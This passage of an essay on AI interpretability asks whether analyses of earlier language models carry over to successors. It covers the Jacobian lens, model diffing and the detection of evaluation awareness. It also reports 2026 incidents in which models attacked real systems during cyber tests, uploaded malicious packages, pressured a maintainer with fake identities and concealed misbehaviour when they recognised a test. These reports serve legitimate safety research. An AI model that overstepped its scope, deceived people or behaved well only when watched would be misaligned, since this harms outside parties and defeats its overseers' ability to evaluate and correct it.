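draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence of the link with perplexity and urged all the leading developers to publish the figures, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship holds, developers could estimate a successor's unspoken reasoning from its pretraining results before studying its internals. It also makes the ability look like one that grows by degrees. But a smooth trend in the score is compatible with many new circuits forming inside, as with other abilities.

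Architecture may matter more. In an ordinary transformer with $L$ layers, information passes through each layer once before the model produces a token. A chain of steps in which each depends on the last can therefore be no more than about $L$ layers long. If the model writes $k$ tokens of working first, each token goes back in at the bottom, and the limit becomes about

$$(k+1)L .$$

A looped transformer sends information through the same $L$ layers $r$ times before producing a token, which gives it a depth of $rL$ without writing anything. If a 60-layer model makes four passes, its silent chains can be 240 layers long, as long as those of an ordinary 60-layer model that has written three tokens of working. This is still far less depth than a thousand written tokens would provide.

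According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. If so, looping may explain part of the jump from 6 minutes to 40. The model would be doing a familiar kind of computation for longer, but looping would still matter a good deal to reverse engineers, because a feature found in layer 30 could hold one intermediate result on the first pass and another on the second. A list of feature locations would therefore also have to record the pass.

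### Reading unspoken words with the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. This method turns a model's activations at any layer into a ranked list of words, so researchers can read some of what the model does not write down.

An older tool, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into scores for possible next tokens, using the step the model normally applies after its last layer. This works only if the middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one. Early layers usually do not, and the resulting words make no sense.

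The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the activations in layer $\ell$ at position $t$ in a text. The researchers measure how a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ affects the last layer's activations $h_{\text{final},t'}$ at that position and all later ones. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand ordinary prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t .$$

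The result is one matrix for each layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they apply that matrix and then the model's own final step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here norm rescales the activations, $W_U$ is the matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

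The averaging is essential. If a prompt instructed the model to write "banana" whenever it meant "yes", the representation of "yes" would appear, on that prompt alone, to stand for bananas. Over a thousand prompts, such unusual uses mostly cancel out, leaving the model's general tendency to put the representation into words.

The researchers applied the lens to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted, but the lens showed "halfway" and "done" along the way, as well as words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". On other inputs, the lens showed that the model had detected a bug in some code, identified what a protein does from its raw sequence, and recognised that search results contained a planted instruction.

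The lens also showed words related to bad behaviour. In a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that score it during training, the researchers found "reward" and "bias". In a model trained to write malicious code, they found "secretly" and "trick". In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" even when the model's output did not mention any such thinking.

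The words the lens lists are still only labels, so they need causal tests. Because each word has its own direction, researchers can easily measure how strongly two words are present in an activation and swap those strengths without changing the rest. The researchers also suppressed this whole set of representations, which they call the J-space. The model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex unspoken reasoning.

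A training experiment further supports the idea that the model reasons silently with the same representations it uses to talk. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. They did not train the behaviour itself, but the model then behaved better in the same situations when uninterrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

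The lens needs no labels from an older model because its words come from the vocabulary of the model under study. To examine a successor, a researcher can compute new matrices from another thousand prompts. That avoids much of the trouble with outdated dictionaries.

But the method works only for concepts expressed by a single token, unless researchers extend it, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average the method relies on. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate matrix to each group and learns how to combine the matrices, mostly by discarding those from bad groups. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. A word's absence from the original lens's output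 was therefore weak evidence that the model was not using the concept.

Most of a model's features also lie outside the J-space. A more serious problem for studying successors is that the lens can describe a new concept only in existing words. If a future model reasoned like tsvibt's set theorists, using ideas that have no words, the lens might return a loose approximation or nothing recognisable. So far, researchers have read only ordinary words through the lens, and the precursors of unspoken reasoning go back to small models. On present evidence, unspoken reasoning is new in degree, though GPT-6 Astra suggests that the degree can change a great deal from one model to the next.

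### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that somebody is probably testing it, undermines other safety evidence directly. Suppose a model would misbehave in a share $m$ of some kind of situation, but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $q$ of the tests, the rate of misbehaviour that testers observe is

$$(1-q)\,m .$$

With $m = 5$ per cent, a model that recognises half the tests scores 2.5 per cent, one that recognises nine in ten scores 0.5 per cent, and one that recognises all of them scores zero, however badly it would behave in real use.

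In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research at Google DeepMind, Neel Nanda says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 per cent for misalignment in Anthropic's tests in 2025. But the model was also far better than earlier ones at recognising when it was being tested, so its score might have reflected better values, better detection of tests or both.

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.5, the report released with the model, compares the model's features at different stages of its later training. Features related to fake or suspicious content had become more active on test scenarios. When the researchers suppressed representations of this kind during the tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases, so recognising the tests had been contributing to its good results.

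Much of the work needed only a very simple tool. As Nanda describes it, the researchers told the model in one prompt that it was in a test and in another that it was talking to a real user, and recorded its activations on each. The difference between the two sets of activations is a steering vector. Removing some of this vector from the model's activations makes the model less likely to think it is in a test, so the same tests become informative again.

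However, the vector may also contain other differences between the two prompts, and pushing activations to unusual values can damage a model's judgement in general. If random vectors of the same size cause a similar increase in misbehaviour, the increase does not show that recognition matters. Even if they do not, the rate under steering is only an estimate of the rate in real use, because users will interact with the unsteered model.

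One of the two lessons Nanda draws from the study is that researchers needed a capable model. They could not have studied evaluation awareness this way a year earlier, because models did not show enough of it. This is the best evidence for premise 4 from any of the three abilities. Even a thorough analysis of an older model might have revealed little about how awareness of tests affects behaviour, because the effect was small.

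The other lesson is that comparing the model's activations on two prompts was enough. Nanda says bluntly that the ambitious project of reverse engineering whole models was useless here. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* makes the same case in writing and uses the study as its motivating example. This counts against premise 4, because comparing activations is an old method that carries over easily between models, and using it didn't require understanding the circuits of Sonnet 4.5 or any earlier Claude model.

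Nanda's second lesson needs qualifying, though. To build the contrast, researchers first had to suspect that the model was recognising tests. They could easily suspect this of Sonnet 4.5 because it sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. A model that recognised tests without mentioning it would not have given them this clue. Nanda makes a related point about sparse autoencoders, which are good at suggesting unexpected explanations but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept researchers already have in mind. The features that grew during Sonnet 4.5's training are an example of the first use.

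The Jacobian lens later provided another way to find evaluation awareness without searching for it specifically. In some alignment tests, the lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" even though the model's output showed no suspicion. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

Features labelled "fake" and "fictional" are ordinary. Any model that has learned to predict novels and news reports probably has them, so an investigator with a list of an older model's features would have seen them and most likely passed over them. They mattered in Sonnet 4.5 because they became active on safety tests and affected its behaviour. This resembles the invented example in which a correctly labelled "Texas" feature acquires a connection to refusal.

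Later training seems to help create such arrangements. Anthropic's researchers used the lens to compare a model with its base version and found that later training had given the J-space the point of view of the assistant the model plays. Reactions such as concern about safety appeared while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a character other than Claude, the lens showed words marking the model's replies as fictional. When the researchers wrote replies for the model that went against its preferences, the lens showed an unspoken "BUT".

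The ability to tell tests from real use appeared much earlier. Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), measured it in 15 open models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones. The classifiers did better on larger models, and the improvement followed a power law, as prediction loss does.

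A classifier of this kind may partly be detecting style, because test questions are often tidier than real requests and even a small model can represent that difference. The classifier also does not show whether the model acts on the difference. But the result makes it unlikely that the ability to recognise tests first appeared in Sonnet 4.5. The ability is new only in degree, while its influence on behaviour looks more like a new combination of old parts, or an old connection that had been too weak to notice.

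A difference of degree can still affect testers abruptly. In the formula above, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.6 barely changes how much evidence a test provides, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes all the evidence that was left. Developers also don't know the value of $q$ for a new model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among the limitations of its safety case that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes, and that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

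## Whether the danger sits mainly in what is new

Premise 3 is that most of the danger lies in a successor's new capabilities. Nobody has measured how much of a model's risk comes from each of its parts, so the evidence is indirect. Some comes from experiments that made models behave badly without teaching them any new skill. The rest comes from incidents in 2026 in which models attacked real computer systems during tests.

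### The case for watching new abilities

A model cannot do harm that is beyond its abilities, whatever its tendencies, and a safety argument can rest on this alone. In November 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for "inability" arguments, which argue that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument requires no knowledge of the model's internals or tendencies, but it does not carry over to a successor that gains those capabilities.

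Developers' rules follow similar logic. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, required safeguards before release once a model reached "High" capability in an area such as cybersecurity. It also required safeguards during development once a model reached "Critical" capability, meaning that it could open up new routes to severe harm.

Misuse strengthens the case that the danger sits mainly in new capabilities, because a criminal already has the bad intent and needs only the model's skill and a way past its refusals. Old abilities also have a track record, since some of the worst things a model can do have probably come to light once millions of people have used it for a year. GPT-6 Astra broke into a simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to break into, so a criminal using the newer model, or the model itself if it malfunctioned, could do more damage even if the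 two models were otherwise the same.

New abilities raise the limit on how much harm a model can do. How much it actually does also depends on its dispositions, meaning what it tends to do, and these can become more dangerous while its abilities stay the same.

### Bad advice and the "toxic persona"

The clearest example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a version trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The original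 GPT-4o was already able to write such a list, but fine-tuning made the model more likely to do so.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the OpenAI researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They measured how strongly each feature was active on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, picked 1,000 whose activation had increased, and steered the model with each one. Ten of these features had especially strong control over misalignment, and the strongest was one they called the "toxic persona".

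Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it give malicious answers without fine-tuning. Steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. The feature was active in every emergently misaligned model examined, and it sometimes signalled misalignment before behavioural tests detected it.

The search could easily have missed a feature that fine-tuning created, because a dictionary trained on pretraining text is unlikely to contain one. But the steering result does not depend on the search being complete. The direction could already produce misbehaviour in the original model, and fine-tuning made it more active.

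When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, for inaccurate advice, it also became broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number, which contains far less information than thousands of written examples. They suggest that so little information was enough because the model already had a representation of bad behaviour that training could draw on.

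Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found much the same in four open models. Fine-tuning strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and jailbreak personas, and weakened features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent in well-behaved models, and could bring misaligned ones back nearly to normal. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text related to these features and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency.

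In these experiments the models became more dangerous using abilities they already had and mostly existing features, which is the opposite of what premise 3 predicts. But the researchers made the models more dangerous on purpose, and a commercial release changes in many more ways at once.

### What the 2026 incidents had in common

The 2026 incidents involved ordinary training and highly capable models, so they are a better test of the premise. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to find a piece of secret data on a practice target. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The usual cyber safeguards were also off.

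Anthropic describes two failures. One is biased reasoning, in which the models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real. The other is recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when doing so could cause harm.

The worst case was Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model could recognise a real system, but it rarely used that ability during the task. When researchers showed separate copies of the model the system outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79 per cent of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident itself, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged such a sign in only 1 per cent of its actions.

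Recognising the danger did not make much difference either. Researchers ran replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, with and without added evidence that the internet was real. The evidence raised the share of replays in which the model's output stated this from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the model went ahead in roughly 45 per cent either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from taking its original route.

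Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, writing that its target was a real company but attacking anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate at which it kept interacting with the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. An internal research model did test whether the internet was real, but wrongly concluded that it was a replica. Those tests may reflect a newer skill, but the model interpreted the results with the same bias.

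Anthropic concludes that these failures were not categorically new. Its earlier reports had described milder versions, such as a model that talked itself into price-fixing after calling it unethical. The opportunity was clearly unusual, since it combined an open connection with a task that in some cases had become impossible. Opportunity is neither an old mechanism nor a new one, and comparing two models' internals would not reveal it.

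### A case that testers called new

AISI's own incident, in July 2026, looks more like something new. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 test runs, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

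The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that AISI had never before seen unprompted deception of that severity aimed at a real person. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI describing the behaviour as "possible, sustained, and new". This is compatible with Anthropic's view of the earlier cases, because AISI was describing conduct that nobody had seen, while Anthropic was classifying the failures behind such conduct. Neither description settles whether the mechanisms were new.

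In October, AISI's researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which replayed the incident in a simulator. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

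After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations that they described as harmful when asked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the models were simply asked whether the maintainer was real, only three Claude models showed a clear gap between answer and action.

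Mythos 5 could evidently judge the conduct correctly, so the failure was in how that judgement affected its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may work better on direct questions than on long, difficult tasks. If so, the new ability to work through long tasks may have exposed an old weakness, since a model that gives up early never reaches the later steps.

Anthropic found a related effect in replays of its own incidents. Mythos 5 stopped in 90 per cent of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Neither investigation identified the features or connections responsible, so the idea that longer tasks expose an old weakness remains a hypothesis.

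### Skill and tendency in successive models

Comparing several models helps a little to separate skill from tendency. The table combines two Anthropic tests with AISI's 100 simulated scenarios. The biased reasoning score runs from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Severely harmful action in Anthropic's test | Attempt to deliver malicious code in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
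| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 4.6 | 39% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 4 | 82% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.7 | 31% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 0.3% |

Opus 4.8 reasoned with slightly more bias than Mythos 5 but did much less harm. This could be because Mythos 5 is more skilled or because it is more reckless. The models' written reasons for holding back offer some support for the first explanation. In AISI's scenarios, when Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles, while most of the newer models mainly said that the attack would be harmful or out of scope.

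GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in these scenarios. This is reassuring about GPT-5.5, as an inability argument implies, but much less so about a successor with the same tendencies and fewer obstacles. The rate of attempts was 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing capability might partly explain the rise. But both models mostly gave harm or scope as their reason for stopping, so their tendencies had probably changed too.

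Anthropic calls Mythos 5.1 the most capable model in its comparison, yet it did far less harm than Mythos 5, so skill alone does not explain the harm. Training seems to have mattered too. Mythos 5's training omitted some exercises that teach a model to accept failure, partly because Anthropic had weak evidence that they made the model lazy. A version trained on a broader set of these exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Both versions came from the same checkpoint midway through training, so a large difference in underlying ability is unlikely.

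Another Anthropic test used deliberately easy exploits to measure willingness instead of skill. None of the eight production models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its scoring carried it out in 38 per cent of runs. The ordinary Opus 4.8 presumably had the skill too, but lacked the tendency.

The improvement in the newest models is hard to interpret because they recognised alignment tests far more often than Mythos 5 did. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The two laboratories also reported very different figures for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, probably because they counted different actions and Anthropic's automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. These numbers are a rough guide to which models behave worse, but not to how any of them would behave in real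 use.

### Old failures that nobody was tracking

The danger may also lie in old parts that nobody has examined. When Anthropic tested its models back to the Claude 4 series after the incidents, the older ones mostly scored worse on biased reasoning than Mythos 5. The company had described examples of the problem before, but had not tracked it closely or measured it across training runs. A review of what was new in Mythos 5 would have had little reason to examine a tendency that its predecessors shared.

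That tendency also varied from model to model. Mythos 5 was worse than the earlier Mythos Preview, which averaged only 2.4, but better than several other earlier models. A comparison with Mythos Preview might have revealed the problem, but one with Opus 4.8 would not have.

One of the four incidents took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic found it only in August. The company's first search, of about 141,000 records, had missed the transcripts that contained it. The model never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated outside systems as part of the exercise and almost never questioned whether it had permission. Both the skill and the carelessness behind the incident were therefore present at least six months before anyone noticed it.

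Such cases count against premise 3, but they do not show that old models were well understood.

### Why the risk does not divide

Premise 3 assumes that the danger can be divided between what is new and what is old. When harm requires both a tendency and a skill, the division breaks down. Let $d$ be the probability that a model attempts some harmful act when the opportunity arises, and $c$ the probability that it succeeds if it tries. The probability of harm is then

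$$H = d\,c .$$

Suppose an old model attempts the act 30 per cent of the time and succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts, so $H$ is 0.6 per cent. Its successor has the same tendency to attempt the act but succeeds in half of its attempts, which raises $H$ to 15 per cent. The new skill accounts for the whole increase, as a defender of premise 3 would expect.

Removing the extra skill would bring $H$ back to 0.6 per cent, eliminating 96 per cent of the successor's risk. Removing the old tendency would eliminate all of it. These shares add up to 196 per cent because most of the risk depends on both the skill and the tendency.

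This is a problem for risk-weighted coverage, which needs the shares to add up to 100 per cent. Suppose researchers have fully explained the tendency but know nothing about the skill. Their coverage is 4 per cent if they assign 96 per cent of the risk to the skill and the rest to the tendency, but 100 per cent if they assign all of it to the tendency, even though the model and their knowledge of it are the same.

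The formula also makes $d$ and $c$ look more independent than they are. A model that predicts a practical obstacle may not try, so its measured $d$ can be low partly because its $c$ is low. A new skill can then raise both numbers at once, making an old tendency look new in the successor model.

Part of premise 3 is still right. New capabilities help developers judge how much more harm a successor could do than its predecessor, and therefore when to look harder. But they are a poor guide to where in the model to look, because the best place to intervene may be an old disposition that a new capability has made dangerous. The pessimistic argument depends on the stronger claim that earlier analysis has little bearing on most of the danger. That claim is wrong wherever researchers understand the disposition. In the case of emergent misalignment, they understood it well enough to suppress the behaviour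 through a feature that existed before the fine-tuning.

Researchers have no comparable explanation for the 2026 incidents. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. It used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions to examine 234 actions in which Mythos 5 had called its surroundings simulated. For 44 of these actions, the descriptions indicated that the surroundings were real. The descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, and Anthropic regards the result as only weak evidence that the model's statements did not match its internal state.

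## What earlier work still gives when a mechanism is new

Premise 4, that earlier analysis does not help with new mechanisms, is true by definition for the label and location of a new component. But someone studying a successor model also has hypotheses from earlier models, methods that worked on them, and an older model for comparison. AI agents can now repeat much of the analysis automatically. Premise 4 is wrong to the extent that these resources help with new mechanisms.

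### Hypotheses

An old hypothesis can be useful even if it often turns out wrong, because testing it usually takes less work than searching a model without one. But it directs researchers' attention to things that resemble what they have already seen.

Earlier research guided part of Jiralerspong and Bricken's comparison of models from different developers. It had suggested that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to discuss topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, so they expected to find ideological features in Chinese models, and did. They did not expect the feature that controls copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. They found it by having another language model label the features, then using steering to test those with potentially concerning labels.

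Selecting features by their labels reintroduces old assumptions, because a feature can matter even when its label sounds harmless, as the features labeled "fake" and "fictional" did in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team thinks most insights from models that differ greatly from future ones are not directly useful, and mainly show which methods work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a project the team supervised, which found features that seemed to respond to people and things the model knew facts about. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, or claim not to know the answer to a simple question. The team thinks this finding mattered more as evidence that sparse autoencoders are good for exploration than as an insight into invented answers.

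If the team is right, premise 4 is mostly true about findings but weaker about methods. Negative results about methods also carry over. Because the team got disappointing results with classifiers built from dictionary features, researchers studying the next model can try a simpler classifier first.

### Comparing a new model with an old one

Model diffing is the method that most directly targets what is new. A standard crosscoder gives each entry $i$ in its dictionary one direction in each model, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, and training reduces the two models' reconstruction errors together. Researchers then estimate how far an entry belongs to model A from the relative lengths of its directions:

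$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert} .$$

A value near 0.5 means that the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means that it belongs only to model A.

This design strongly favours shared features. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of length 1 to the activations of any model that has it. An entry for that concept can reduce the average squared error by up to $2p$ if both models have the concept, but by only $p$ if just one does. When entries are scarce, an exclusive concept therefore has to be about twice as common as a shared one to get an entry.

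Even the entries that look most exclusive to one model are usually partly shared. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 entries most biased towards Llama had an average $R_i$ of 0.89. At that value, an entry's direction in Qwen is about one-eighth as long as in Llama.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's alternative, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, reserves 5 per cent of its 131,072 entries in advance for the first model alone and 5 per cent for the second alone. The two models share the rest. An entry reserved for Qwen has no direction in Llama, so Llama's errors cannot pull it towards a shared concept. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor using it would not notice that the French word expresses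 something new. In this comparison, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder adds a section for words that exist in only one of the languages.

The clearest test of the design is still the artificial one, in which 102 of 2,048 concepts were exclusive to one model, because nobody has a complete list of the real differences between two language models. Jiralerspong and Bricken passed the second simulated model's concepts through a random transformation to imitate a different architecture, then trained three kinds of crosscoder on 800 million pairs of activations. The dedicated design's advantage was greatest when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts, as is probably normal in a real model. Some of the features it wrongly flagged as exclusive were shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

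The most important finding for premise 4 is that all three designs learned the exclusive concepts late, and the dedicated design only shortened the delay. If training ends too early or the dictionary is too small, the two models will look more alike than they are. The method carries over to a new model, but it works better on what that model shares with the old one.

The delay could be longer in practice than in the artificial test, which assigned frequencies at random and so did not make exclusive concepts systematically rarer than shared ones. If networks learn common skills first, a successor's new concepts will tend to be rare as well as exclusive. By the calculation above, a new concept that is a tenth as common as a shared one would remove a twentieth as much error.

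### Translating a direction from Llama to Qwen

A crosscoder can also translate a known direction from one model into another. Jiralerspong and Bricken started with a sycophancy direction in Llama, which makes the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The direction came from other researchers' method, without a crosscoder, and did not closely match any entry in the crosscoder's dictionary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38).

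They found the shared entries whose Llama directions were most similar to the sycophancy direction $v^A$, and averaged the same entries' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to closer matches:

$$v^B = \frac{\sum_i s_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_i s_i}, \qquad s_i = \cos(v^A, d_i^A).$$

Steering Qwen with $v^B$ made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. A location can therefore carry over even between models from different developers, once researchers have a translation. But this procedure uses only the dictionary's shared entries, so it can translate only what those entries can express. It cannot find a direction for something that exists only in the successor.

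An "exclusive" feature may be a new mechanism or just a new way of storing something old. For example, the crosscoder places a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen's section because Llama seems to have no single matching direction, but Llama may still know about the party's positions. To check this independently, the researchers trained a direct linear map between the two models, used it to translate the feature and steered both models. The effects did not match, which supports the claim that Llama has no single matching direction.

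A comparison of features can also miss new combinations. In the invented example where training connects an existing "Texas" feature to refusals, both versions of the model have the same features, so the list of exclusive features would be empty. Many successors are fine-tuned from an earlier model, and Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, where two entries may represent one shared feature.

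Most features that the method marks as exclusive do not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore recommend using it for screening, followed by steering and other tests. As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied the method to frontier models.

### Tools that researchers rebuild for each model

With many newer methods, researchers reuse only the procedure from the older model and train or fit the tool again on the successor. This avoids outdated labels and locations.

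*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns activations into prose. It uses two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. For example, if an activation encodes that the user is a nurse and the description leaves this out, the reconstruction will probably be worse.

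Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained this tool for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. While auditing Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they confirmed the findings with other methods. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These results are good evidence against a strong version of premise 4, because the researchers did not need an old label for each thing the descriptions revealed.

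Starting from a copy of the successor helps because the copy already has whatever new concepts the successor has learned. But training rewards a description for letting the second model recover the activation, whether or not the description is true, so it can contain invented details. A concept without an ordinary name may also come out as a rough paraphrase.

Activation oracles, which appeared in December 2025, also produce ordinary language. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes them as language models trained to answer questions about their own activations. An investigator can ask about a particular suspicion, but has to think of the question first.

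Other tools need less work. The Jacobian lens requires only a matrix for each layer, as does Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version once it is fitted. Shone and Dunlap used the neurons of open models without training anything extra, choosing them by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the models about as well as trained methods.

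| Tool | What researchers redo for a successor | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder or crosscoder | The dictionary and its labels | A list of features to investigate |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two trained copies of the successor | Written descriptions of activations |
| Activation oracle | A model trained to read activations | Answers to questions |
| Jacobian lens | One matrix per layer | Ranked lists of words |
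| Individual neurons | Only the descriptions | Detectors and steering directions |

Few published papers report the computing resources they used, but Jiralerspong and Bricken do. Collecting activations from a pair of models took about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 AI chips. Training each crosscoder took another 24 hours on one chip. Labelling and testing the features required about 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 for each comparison.

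That makes 96 chip-hours for one comparison, or $288 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. If each query cost just one cent, interpreting the dictionary would cost $5,000, about 17 times as much as making it. The models had only 8 to 20 billion parameters, and these figures leave out preliminary experiments. A frontier model would cost more, especially with a natural language autoencoder, which requires training two copies of the model.

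### Whether cheap repetition makes transfer unimportant

If researchers could fully analyse every new model in a few days, it would hardly matter whether old findings carried over, just as programmers do not worry about outdated test results when they can rerun all the tests overnight. The pessimistic argument would then fail at premise 4, however novel or dangerous the new mechanisms were.

Today's tools are far from a full analysis, but the earlier invented example shows how much even a partial one could help. There, new mechanisms carried 70 per cent of the risk, and researchers had explained 60 per cent of the shared mechanisms and none of the new ones, for a risk-weighted coverage of 18 per cent. Suppose that retrained tools work only half as well on new mechanisms and explain 30 per cent of them. Coverage becomes

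$$0.6\times30 + 0.3\times70 = 39 \text{ per cent}.$$

But if researchers can explain only 5 per cent of the shared mechanisms, which seems closer to the truth, and 2.5 per cent of the new ones, they can explain about 3 per cent of the successor's mechanisms overall. Tools that worked as well on the new mechanisms as on the shared ones would raise that only to 5 per cent, so the main problem would be that the tools explain too little of any model.

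Training several crosscoders can uncover features that a single run misses by chance. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five dedicated crosscoders on Llama and Qwen, with different random starts or numbers of reserved entries. All five found the broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and four found the one for American exceptionalism. The narrower pro-China features appeared in only two or three. If every run had an independent two-in-five chance of finding a feature, the chance that all five would miss it would be $0.6^5$, or about 8 per cent. But more runs of the same kind will not help if a feature is too rare for any of them to learn.

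Old findings also remain useful as tests of the new tools. A successor that can name the capital of the state containing Dallas probably represents Texas as an intermediate step. If a retrained tool doesn't find that step, researchers have little reason to trust it when it finds no deception. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, since a tool that finds familiar steps may still miss unfamiliar ones.

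### Olah's curve

Retrained tools still have to produce something that a person can understand. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written in 2019 by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes how Olah thinks interpretability changes as models improve. In Olah's view, very simple models are easy to understand. Better models are at first harder to interpret, because they form confused concepts that only partly capture what matters. Near human level, their concepts become clear and match the ones people use, but beyond that level they become increasingly alien.

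If the curve is right, it supports premise 4 more strongly than missing labels do. Researchers would develop their methods on models with clear concepts, and those methods would start to fail just as models became most capable. tsvibt's layperson listening to set theorists has the same problem, since a better recording of the conversation would not help.
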